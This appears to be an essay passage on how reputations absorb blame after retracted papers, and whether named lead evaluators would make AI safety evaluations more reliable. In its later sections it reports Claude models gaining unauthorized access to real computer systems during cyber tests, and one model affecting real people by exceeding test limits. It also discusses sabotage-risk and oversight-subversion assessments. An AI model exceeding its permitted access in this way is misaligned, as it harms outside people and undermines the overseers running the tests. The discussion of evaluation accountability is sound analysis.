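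The delay before a retraction varies widely between publishers. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) reports a median of 41 days at IEEE, an engineering and computing publisher, and an average of five years at PLoS, which publishes mainly in biology and medicine.

### When readers know whom to blame

Researchers usually measure a scientist's reputation by how often later papers cite their work. After a retraction, they look at citations to the scientist's older papers. Those papers haven't changed, so if citations to them fall further than citations to similar papers, readers have probably lost trust in the scientist.

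Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, found that citations to scientists' earlier papers fell by about 10% after a retraction, relative to scientists with no retractions. When the cause was fraud or misconduct, eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones. After honest mistakes, the drop in citations was not statistically significant, and eminence made no clear difference. Readers seem to treat honest mistakes as bad luck.

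The study mostly followed one author per retraction, the scientist in charge of the research, and it included people who had written the paper alone or had several retractions. In such cases, readers can usually tell who was responsible, as they can when an audit has one named partner. A strong reputation then acts as a bond, because the scientists with the strongest reputations lose the most.

### When readers have to guess

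Most papers have several authors, and readers rarely know which of them made the error. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) studied how blame divides among coauthors. They examined 276 retracted papers by teams whose members had no other retraction and had not reported the error themselves. The 732 authors had written 12,290 earlier papers, counting a shared paper once for each of these authors. The researchers compared each earlier paper with two others from the same field and year that had been cited about equally often before the retraction.

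They counted an author as eminent if they were in the top tenth of the sample on the h-index, which combines how many papers a person has written with how often others cite them. The table gives the changes in citations implied by their estimates:

| Author | Most eminent co-author | Change in citations to the author's earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Eminent | Eminent | +1% |
| Eminent | Not eminent | −5% |
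| Not eminent | Not eminent | −9% |
| Not eminent | Eminent | −14% |

Eminent authors lost little, whoever they had worked with. Ordinary authors lost more, and seemed to lose most when they had an eminent co-author. The gap between the last two rows is less certain, because the researchers compared each row only with the first. But ordinary authors also lost much less when more of their co-authors had never published before, a separate result that is consistent with the gap.

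Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which readers start with a belief about each author and revise it when the paper turns out to be false. One false contribution is enough to ruin the paper, so with two authors

chance that the paper is false = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

where a and b are the chances that each author contributes something false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reliable researcher does so in 1% of papers and an unreliable one in 10%. Readers think a newcomer is 50% likely to be reliable and an established researcher 95% likely.

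If these two write a paper together, it will be false 2.4% of the time when the newcomer is reliable and 11.3% of the time when the newcomer is not. Readers thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand. After a retraction, they should therefore put the chance that the newcomer is reliable at 2.4 / (2.4 + 11.3), or 18%. The same reasoning extends to longer author lists:

| Authors of the retracted paper | Belief that a newcomer is reliable (50% before) | Belief that an established researcher is reliable (95% before) |
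|---|---|---|
| One person | 9% | 66% |
| One newcomer, one established researcher | 18% | 89% |
| Two newcomers | 30% | – |
| Six newcomers | 44% | – |
| One newcomer, five established researchers | 33% | 92% |

A long author list reduces the reputation each author stands to lose from a retraction and shifts more of the remaining loss to junior authors. A newcomer publishing alone would lose 41 points of reputation, while six newcomers publishing together lose only about six each. Their combined loss is about 35 points, most of what the lone newcomer would lose, but each decides how careful to be based on their own share. When five of the six are established, the newcomer loses 17 points and the others lose three each.

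Another possible reason eminent authors escape citation losses is that they design the research and leave the technical work, where most errors arise, to junior colleagues. Jin and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they adjusted for each author's place in the list, which in many fields reflects their role, and the results hardly changed. Second, they looked at people who became eminent after the paper came out but before it was retracted. These authors lost few if any citations, although their new status didn't change the part they had played in the faulty paper. Readers seem to have judged them by their standing at the time of the retraction.

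The researchers also studied scientists who had several papers retracted with different co-authors, which makes it obvious who was at fault. The common author's earlier work lost many citations, while citations to the co-authors' work rose. Scientists' standing no longer made a clear difference, which supports the idea that reputation protects people only while readers are guessing who is to blame. The study did not reproduce Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger's finding that eminent scientists suffer more after misconduct, but the two studies made different comparisons.

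Readers seldom get this kind of help. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, 89% of the authors appear in only one retraction.

Mongeon and Larivière's *Costly Collaborations* (2014) used retraction notices, which sometimes identify the person responsible. It followed 1,038 biomedical authors for five years before and after a retraction and compared them with 1,862 other scientists. According to Memon and colleagues, the consequences generally depended on an author's responsibility in cases of misconduct but not error.

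Two figures on eminent scientists fit the view that one retraction seldom ruins them. About 3.3% of the scientists most cited over their whole careers have had at least one retraction, according to EASE's *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions* (2025). American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions* (2025) reports that 22 Nobel laureates have retracted 41 papers between them. Both figures leave out scientists whom a retraction may have kept from joining these groups.

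A bond that falls on junior staff is useful where they control the quality of the work, for instance by running the experiments, but it does little to restrain a senior scientist who sets impossible deadlines or never looks at the data. In 2020, Ohio State University found a former member of Carlo Croce's cancer laboratory culpable for manipulating and reusing images in four papers. It cleared Croce of direct misconduct but found serious failures of management and oversight in the laboratory, according to Retraction Watch's *Japanese institute finds materials researcher with 41 retractions guilty of ‘extensive’ manipulation*. A reader could not have learned of either finding from the author list alone.

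*An index to quantify scientific debt* (2026) proposes a score that counts a retraction equally against every co-author and accounts for how long the paper went uncorrected. Readers would then not have to guess how to divide the blame, and eminent authors would have more reason to check their colleagues' data, much as partners who share a firm's losses have reason to watch one another. But the score would also penalize co-authors who could not have detected the fraud, and give every author of a doubtful paper a reason to fight its retraction.

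### Who stops publishing

Citations to earlier work are a poor measure of what newcomers lose, because someone whose first paper is retracted has no earlier work. The larger risk for them is that their career ends. Memon and colleagues followed 14,579 authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015, excluding people with several retractions. They counted an author as having left scientific publishing if they published nothing more by 2020 or had an unusually long gap between papers.

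Among those who left, 45.9% did so in the year of the retraction or the year before. Most authors were still publishing. The researchers' main statistical model includes 5,225 departures, which implies that about 2,400 authors, or one in six of all authors, stopped around the time of the retraction.

Some of them would have stopped anyway. A student who writes one paper and then takes a job in industry counts as leaving around the time of the retraction if the retraction comes within a year. To account for this, the researchers matched 2,743 of the authors with scientists who had no retraction but had the same gender and field, a similar record and a paper published in the same year. Authors with a retraction still left earlier than their matches.

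The main model estimates that authors were about 5.7 times as likely to leave in a given year after a retraction. This estimate is probably too high. Nobody in the sample could have left before publishing the paper that was later retracted, so leaving looks rarer in the years before retraction than it would for scientists in general. The matched comparison is better evidence that retractions shorten careers, though it gives less information about how much.

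Authors in their first three years of publishing were much more likely to leave than more experienced ones. People whose papers were retracted for misconduct or plagiarism left more often than those who had made a mistake. Women made up 30% of those who left around the time of the retraction and 25.5% of the others, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for experience and other factors.

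Three-quarters of the retracted papers attracted no online attention in the six months before or after the retraction. Among the rest, the gap between their authors and the matched scientists grew with the amount of attention. More serious cases attract more attention, so publicity may not be the cause. But the pattern fits the audit evidence from China, where clients dismissed punished auditors more often when the press covered the case.

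Scientists who continued to publish after a retraction kept more of their old collaborators and gained more new ones over the next five years than similar scientists without a retraction. The collaborators who stayed were less senior and less productive, but the new ones had more citations. Memon and colleagues suggest that these scientists may have worked harder at finding partners, or that a person anxious to avoid a second retraction makes a careful co-author. The comparison includes only people who published again, so it leaves out those whom the retraction hurt most.

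Together with the citation results, this suggests that scientists' personal stakes in a paper are very uneven. An established scientist on a team paper can expect to lose a few citations, while a newcomer may lose a career, despite having the least say in whether the paper is ready to publish. Chinese auditors without a track record were in a similar position when a colleague's audit failed.

### Authors who correct their own errors

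*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) examined 667 retracted papers and their 1,737 authors, separating authors who reported the error to the journal from those who did not. When somebody else exposed the error, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by 4.7% in the first two years and by 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors reported it themselves, citations to their earlier papers did not fall significantly. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations in both cases.

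Authors are probably more willing to report innocent errors than fraud, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the difference reflects the type of error rather than the decision to report it. Still, readers evidently don't punish every retraction, and scientists who find a mistake in their own work have some reason to report it.

Authors may not have a strong enough reason to report their own errors. The average retracted paper lost 2.88 citations a year. Authors who had not reported the error lost another 2.36 a year across all their earlier papers. Suppose an author cares only about citations and thinks the chance of discovery is p. The author loses 2.88 citations a year by reporting the error and expects to lose p × (2.88 + 2.36) by staying silent. Reporting is the better choice only if p is above 55%. If damage to the author's career made the second loss ten times as large, an 11%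 chance of discovery would be enough. Only 22% of the retractions in the study's database were self-reported.

Auditors seem to get less credit for candour than scientists do, since American partners got worse assignments after issuing adverse opinions. This may be because other scientists, who judge an author, benefit from a correction by no longer relying on the mistake, whereas a client's managers, who judge the auditor, gain little from an adverse opinion.

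### Universities and employers

Whether the author's university suffers too depends on who is reacting. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found that the fall in citations did not spread to the authors' institutions or to innocent co-authors. The finding about institutions is unsurprising, since scientists choose which papers to cite and seldom need to think about the university.

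Jiao, Lyandres and Ren (2026), in *Innovations and (Shocks to) Industry-Academia Collaboration*, linked retractions at Chinese universities to patents that listed companies filed with those universities between 2009 and 2022. When a company's partner universities had more retractions, the company formed 26–85% fewer new university partnerships in the short run. That range is very wide, and the paper is inconsistent about existing partnerships, which were disrupted according to the abstract but became more likely to continue according to the introduction. The fall in new partnerships is still evidence that a university can lose business because of what its researchers published.

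Doubt can also reach scientists who had nothing to do with the paper or the university. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2012), in *Retractions*, found that earlier papers on related subjects lost 5–10% of their citations, and more when the cause was misconduct. Some caution is justified, because papers that cite retracted work have about three times the odds of being retracted as others from the same journal and year, according to *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*

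Governments can penalize universities directly for retractions. India's national rankings now give institutions negative marks for retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025). This gives universities a reason to supervise their researchers, but also to discourage retractions.

Employers can find out who was responsible more easily than readers can, because they can examine laboratory records and question the team. Caixin Global's *Elite Chinese University Fires Researchers Over Faked Nature Study* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Tongji University in Shanghai punished both a senior and a junior author over fabricated data in a *Nature* paper. It dismissed the dean, Wang Ping, and fired the researcher Jin Jiali. Critics on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers, had already pointed out statistically impossible patterns in the data.

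Universities often wait for this kind of outside pressure. Times Higher Education's *Rise of Chinese social media sleuth ‘exposes research failures’* reports that after a Chinese social media user posted videos about suspect papers, the universities involved opened investigations within days and removed several scholars from their positions. An employer that acts only after public exposure can still divide the blame more fairly than readers do, but it does little to help expose careless work.

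## Whose reputation stands behind an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, reported so that other people can rely on the result. Both developers and outside organizations run these tests. METR and Apollo Research look for dangerous abilities and behaviour, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work for the British government, and the research group Epoch AI runs benchmarks. When an AI evaluation turns out to be wrong, readers often know only which organization to suspect, whereas a retracted journal paper names its authors.

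### Whose names are on the reports

In October 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that the models would sabotage people's work to be very low but not negligible. The report lists four authors and two internal reviewers. The outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), has only METR's name at the top. The title page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, names only the company, although the report includes Claude's review of one of its risk assessments.

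METR names individual contributors on some of its reports and only itself on others. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR lists all three as contributors. Sixteen days later it published two more reports and listed itself as the only author. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with the company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

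Anthropic has also investigated two sets of tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) has no personal byline at the top, and *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) credits the company's Alignment team.

| Report | Name at the top | What it discloses about changes or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, October 2025 | Four authors, two internal reviewers | Published with METR's review |
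| METR, review of that report, October 2025 | METR | Appendix on how the report and review changed |
| Anthropic, risk report, August 2026 | Anthropic | Sections on redactions and policy changes |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity incidents, September 2026 | No person | The first search missed an incident |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Three contributors | No redactions, minor edits after Anthropic's comments |
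| Anthropic, AISI incident, October 2026 | Alignment team | Published alongside an independent report |
| METR, automated R&D review, November 2026 | METR | Describes the important redactions |
| METR, acceleration assessment, November 2026 | METR | Lists important evidence it could and could not discuss |

Unlike the signature of a British senior statutory auditor, none of these bylines identifies one person as responsible. METR's named review was also more limited. Its contributors worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while the unsigned reports drew on extensive private data.

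Being listed as an author of a research paper may not commit a person to much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders could audit AI companies. According to a footnote, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper, except for the corresponding author, Miles Brundage. This is an honest description of how large groups write, and it leaves one person standing behind the whole text. An evaluation report could likewise name a lead evaluator who stands behind all of it.

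METR records changes more consistently than it names people. It published two versions of its March review of another Anthropic sabotage report (METR, 2026). In May it again published two versions of a review, after first finding that a different Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Both reviews have an appendix on the differences between versions. But METR was mostly responding to changes in Anthropic's drafts, which is closer to an auditor arguing with a client before the accounts come out than to a restatement. Readers have no register of evaluations that later proved wrong.

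AI companies have also begun leaving individuals' names off mathematics papers. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists Claude as the author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) discusses a paper whose only listed author is "OpenAI". When the post named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck objected that the whole company had contributed. The American audit firms made much the same argument against partner signatures.

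Most publishers do not accept an AI tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. *What does generative AI mean for science?* (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett) describes one way around this, a physics paper that lists an OpenAI manager "on behalf of" ChatGPT. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* reports that some mathematicians refused to sign the Leiden Declaration, which reserves authorship for humans, because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve the credit. Readers can check a proof without trusting its author, but they usually can't repeat the tests in an evaluation. They therefore need someone behind the evaluation who would lose something by being careless, and a model can't fill that role because it has no salary or career.

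### What laws and auditing proposals require

Developers can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign agree to make particular managers responsible for serious risks, but they don't have to publish the name of whoever led an evaluation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act also relies largely on developers' own disclosures, and neither law has an equivalent of Form AP.

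Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss the weaknesses of both American laws. Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants independent auditors to examine whole companies instead of single models. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing* summarizes a paper Brundage led, whose recommendations include accreditation for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The summary does not list a named lead auditor among the recommendations.

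An audit of a whole AI company would cover everything from model behaviour to computer security. Nobody is an expert in all of it, which makes it harder to hold one person responsible. Yet the audit of a multinational bank is just as broad and still has an engagement partner. A body modelled on the PCAOB could copy the PCAOB's form for naming the engagement partner, but it would first need the power to decide who may do audits and to punish a firm that files false information, as the PCAOB can.

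Apollo Research's approach would make it easier to attribute individual findings. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators working inside a developer try to verify or disprove specific safety claims. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), signed by the "Apollo Research Team", announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months at OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert human control during internal use. It would be fairer to ask one named person to answer for a single claim than for a whole report.

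### What happened to people after three evaluations went wrong

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that its contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier. The researchers added a line to their paper thanking OpenAI on the same day as the o3 announcement.

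An Epoch contractor then complained in a post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to The Decoder, the contractor said the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under his own name: "We made a mistake in not being more transparent about OpenAI's involvement." He said OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed orally not to train on them. Epoch planned to check results on problems OpenAI had not seen, but the project's lead said this set did not exist yet.

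Besiroglu left Epoch in April 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI. Nothing suggests that the dispute forced him out, and his apology evidently didn't stop investors from backing him. Epoch kept its funders too. It lists an $8.5 million grant from Coefficient Giving that month, its largest from that funder until then. A mild outcome may have been fair, because the complaint was about secrecy over money and did not show that the score was wrong. Besiroglu was also answering for a secrecy clause in a contract with the developer.

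The other two cases involved tests of how well Claude models can break into computer systems. In the first, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. One outside organization built all four tests. In explaining the mistake, Anthropic calls the organization "the same evaluation partner" and doesn't identify the person who set up the network.

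AISI deliberately left its tests connected to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the test and affected real people and organizations. AISI published a report on the incident in August 2026 and has since changed the practice.

A published name would have been a poor guide to blame in the AISI case, because whoever ran the tests was following the institute's normal practice. The institute could correct that practice for all its staff at once. A name might have been more useful in the first case. If one engineer set up the faulty network, that engineer's next employer would want to know that, and whether anyone had checked the work.

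### Finding out that an evaluation was wrong

The deterrent to careless work is the chance that a failure is discovered (p), multiplied by the chance that people blame the right person (q) and by what that person then loses (L). For AI evaluations, p is probably low because AI developers replace their models within months and few people go back to test the old ones. Companies, by contrast, publish new accounts every year, and old errors often surface when the new figures do not fit.

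Anthropic's search for incidents shows that a failure can easily stay hidden. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test, and found three of the four incidents. It found the fourth, which dated from January 2026, in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then searched a wider selection of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's involvement therefore helped before METR had read the transcripts collected for it. But only Anthropic could have done the search, because it had the records.

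Judgements about rare disasters are even harder to check. Suppose an evaluator says that each of 20 models has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the true figure is 5%. If the risks are independent, there is still a 36% chance that no catastrophe happens, compared with 82% if the evaluator was right. Twenty models without a catastrophe are therefore weak evidence that the evaluator did good work.

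Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. This protects careless evaluators, because other experts may defend an overly generous interpretation of a model's behaviour. An auditor who skips a required check, by contrast, has broken a written standard.

Narrower claims are easier to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a claim in Anthropic's public risk report that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had also read the private version, found an indicator there that implied a factor of 1.97 and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

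Readers can't check METR's own conclusions in the same way, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its acceleration assessment. Another evaluator with the same access could check them, but developers don't always use several evaluators to check the same conclusions. OpenAI has taken on four: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. According to Mowshowitz, each has its own focus. Together they will cover more, but one will be less likely to expose another's mistake.

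### Tracing the mistake to a person

Colleagues know who did the work, and people at rival organizations can often guess because the field is small. So q is above zero even for an unsigned report, though most readers have no way to find out who did the work. A plain list of contributors would only partly solve the problem. Readers of retracted papers tend to spare eminent authors and blame the others, and readers of a failed evaluation might likewise blame an organization's junior staff.

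Publishing each evaluator's judgement would be more useful than publishing a list of their names. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the acceleration assessment thought Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had probably doubled in speed. The rest were presumably less sure. If METR published each person's estimate beside their name, readers could later see who had been right, and nobody would have to answer for a majority view they had argued against.

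Using AI in evaluations makes it harder to trace who is responsible. Anthropic's first search for incidents relied on AI agents, which missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. A person must have decided that the agents' search was good enough, but readers can't tell who from a byline that names only a team or company.

Some failures will be the developer's fault. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope of Apollo's assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. If a problem later appears in another part of the training, readers could blame the person who led the assessment for not examining what OpenAI had put off limits.

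### The developer as client and next employer

Evaluators do not need a licence that a regulator could revoke. Governments, funders and other researchers can stop trusting them, but developers have the most direct power over their careers because they control access to the models and can offer evaluators well-paid jobs.

People already move between evaluators and AI developers. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak was at AISI and Mikita Balesni was at Apollo Research. By the autumn of 2026 both worked on safety at OpenAI, which then fired them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, and earlier reports said they had allegedly shared it with an outside AI safety organization. They denied the accusation in an open letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt'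 firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that those fired had worked on the investigation into a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three fired researchers said that OpenAI was putting its corporate interests before safety and that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and were not fired for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, so the case does not show that a developer punished anyone for an unwelcome finding. But a prospective employer who looks up the three names will find OpenAI's accusation without the evidence needed to judge it.

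Developers can also influence outside evaluators by controlling which staff do the work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff who work inside the company, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are good reasons, but a developer could also turn away someone known for awkward findings, much as some audit clients avoid strict partners. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the work, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refuses.

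Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes among its conditions for independence that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. An evaluator could meet both conditions and still be offered a job there later. Organizations can face a similar temptation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

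Gyges (2026) goes further, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to stand aside. Naming evaluators publicly would let readers look for such ties, which is useful even if it doesn't make anyone more careful. But Gyges's conclusion is too strong, because two months after the article METR wrote that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

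### A worked example

Suppose a lead evaluator at a non-profit hopes to move to a developer. A damaged reputation would cost her $200,000 a year in pay for ten years, or about $1.5 million today at a 5% discount rate. If she does careless work, the failure has a 5% chance of coming to light. If it does, the chance that people trace it to her is 20% when the report is unsigned and 80% when it names her. All these figures are invented.

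Her expected loss from careless work is $15,000 (0.05 × 0.2 × $1.5 million) if the report is unsigned and $60,000 if it names her. If she values the evenings and weekends that careful work would take at $40,000, she works carefully only when her name is on the report.

Now suppose she finds ambiguous signs that a model is dangerous. She can leave them out, with the same chance of exposure as before, or report them and risk annoying the developers she hopes to work for. Assume reporting them carries a 2% chance of the same $1.5 million loss if the report is unsigned and a 10% chance if it names her.

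| | Unsigned report | Named report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of leaving the finding out | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected cost of reporting it | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Net gain from leaving it out | $15,000 | $90,000 |

In this case, naming her makes the problem worse, because it quadruples the expected loss from hiding the finding but multiplies the loss from reporting it by five. American audit partners whose firms reassigned them after adverse opinions faced a similar choice.

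The answer changes if the developer already knows who she is, as OpenAI will know the evaluators it approves. Leaving her name off the report then gives her little protection. If reporting the finding carries an 8% risk when the report is unsigned and 9% when it names her, naming her cuts her net gain from omitting the finding from $105,000 to $75,000, which weakens her incentive to stay quiet but doesn't remove it.

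Better detection helps whether or not the evaluator is named. If a second evaluator's checks raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 15%, leaving the finding out would cost the first evaluator $45,000 in an unsigned report and $180,000 in a named one. Given the risks of reporting in the table, she would do better to report it in both cases.

The example leaves out conscience, which probably matters a lot to people who choose to look for dangers in AI. It also leaves out the career benefits of an unwelcome finding, since researchers often gain standing by exposing a problem. METR's president testified to the US Senate under his own name (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*), and Apollo's chief executive has also testified there. Junior staff get less of this credit when their reports are unsigned. But the prospect of credit could also tempt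 an evaluator to exaggerate a danger, and a false alarm about a rare disaster is as hard to disprove as false reassurance.

### Arguments for and against a named lead evaluator

The bylines, contracts and cases are direct evidence about AI evaluation, but the claim that naming evaluators would make them more careful rests on an analogy with auditing and science, because nobody has measured the effect. METR's named and unnamed reports can't be compared fairly because the work behind them was so different. Form AP brought no clear improvement in average audit quality in its first year, so the analogy also gives little reason to expect quick results.

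Naming individual evaluators would help most where people change employers often. Readers can learn little from Epoch's reputation about someone who left it for a start-up, or from a developer's reputation about a researcher who has just arrived from AISI. A personal record would follow both people to their new jobs. It could also protect a careful evaluator whose organization is discredited, as clean records protected some Chinese auditors when a colleague's audit failed.

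However, an engagement partner can usually demand the client's records and refuse to sign without them, while an AI evaluator may have six weeks, a handful of models and a contract that lets the developer redact the report. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's staff cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Evaluators should not lose their reputation for leaving out findings they could not publish.

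A workable rule would require an evaluation report to name the person with authority to withhold the organization's conclusion. That person is more likely to be a senior manager than the researcher who ran the tests. The report would also record what access that person requested and what the developer refused. Transluce already plans to document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so adding a name would be easy. A permanent number like the PCAOB's Partner ID would let readers keep track of the person after a change of employer.

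An accrediting body could also keep evaluators' names private and publish them only if an evaluation later proved seriously wrong. The developer being tested would usually know who the evaluators were, but other possible employers would not, so an unwelcome finding would do less harm to the evaluators' job prospects. But the public would see only the failures, so evaluators with long records of good work would get no credit for them, and readers could not check for conflicts of interest in advance.

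Even under these rules, evaluators may be tempted to go easy on a company they hope to work for. American law deals with a similar problem by barring an audit firm from auditing a company whose finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. AI developers and evaluators could likewise agree to a waiting period before an evaluator joins a company they have tested. Evaluators would then gain less from pleasing a future employer, but the restriction could also discourage skilled people from becoming evaluators.
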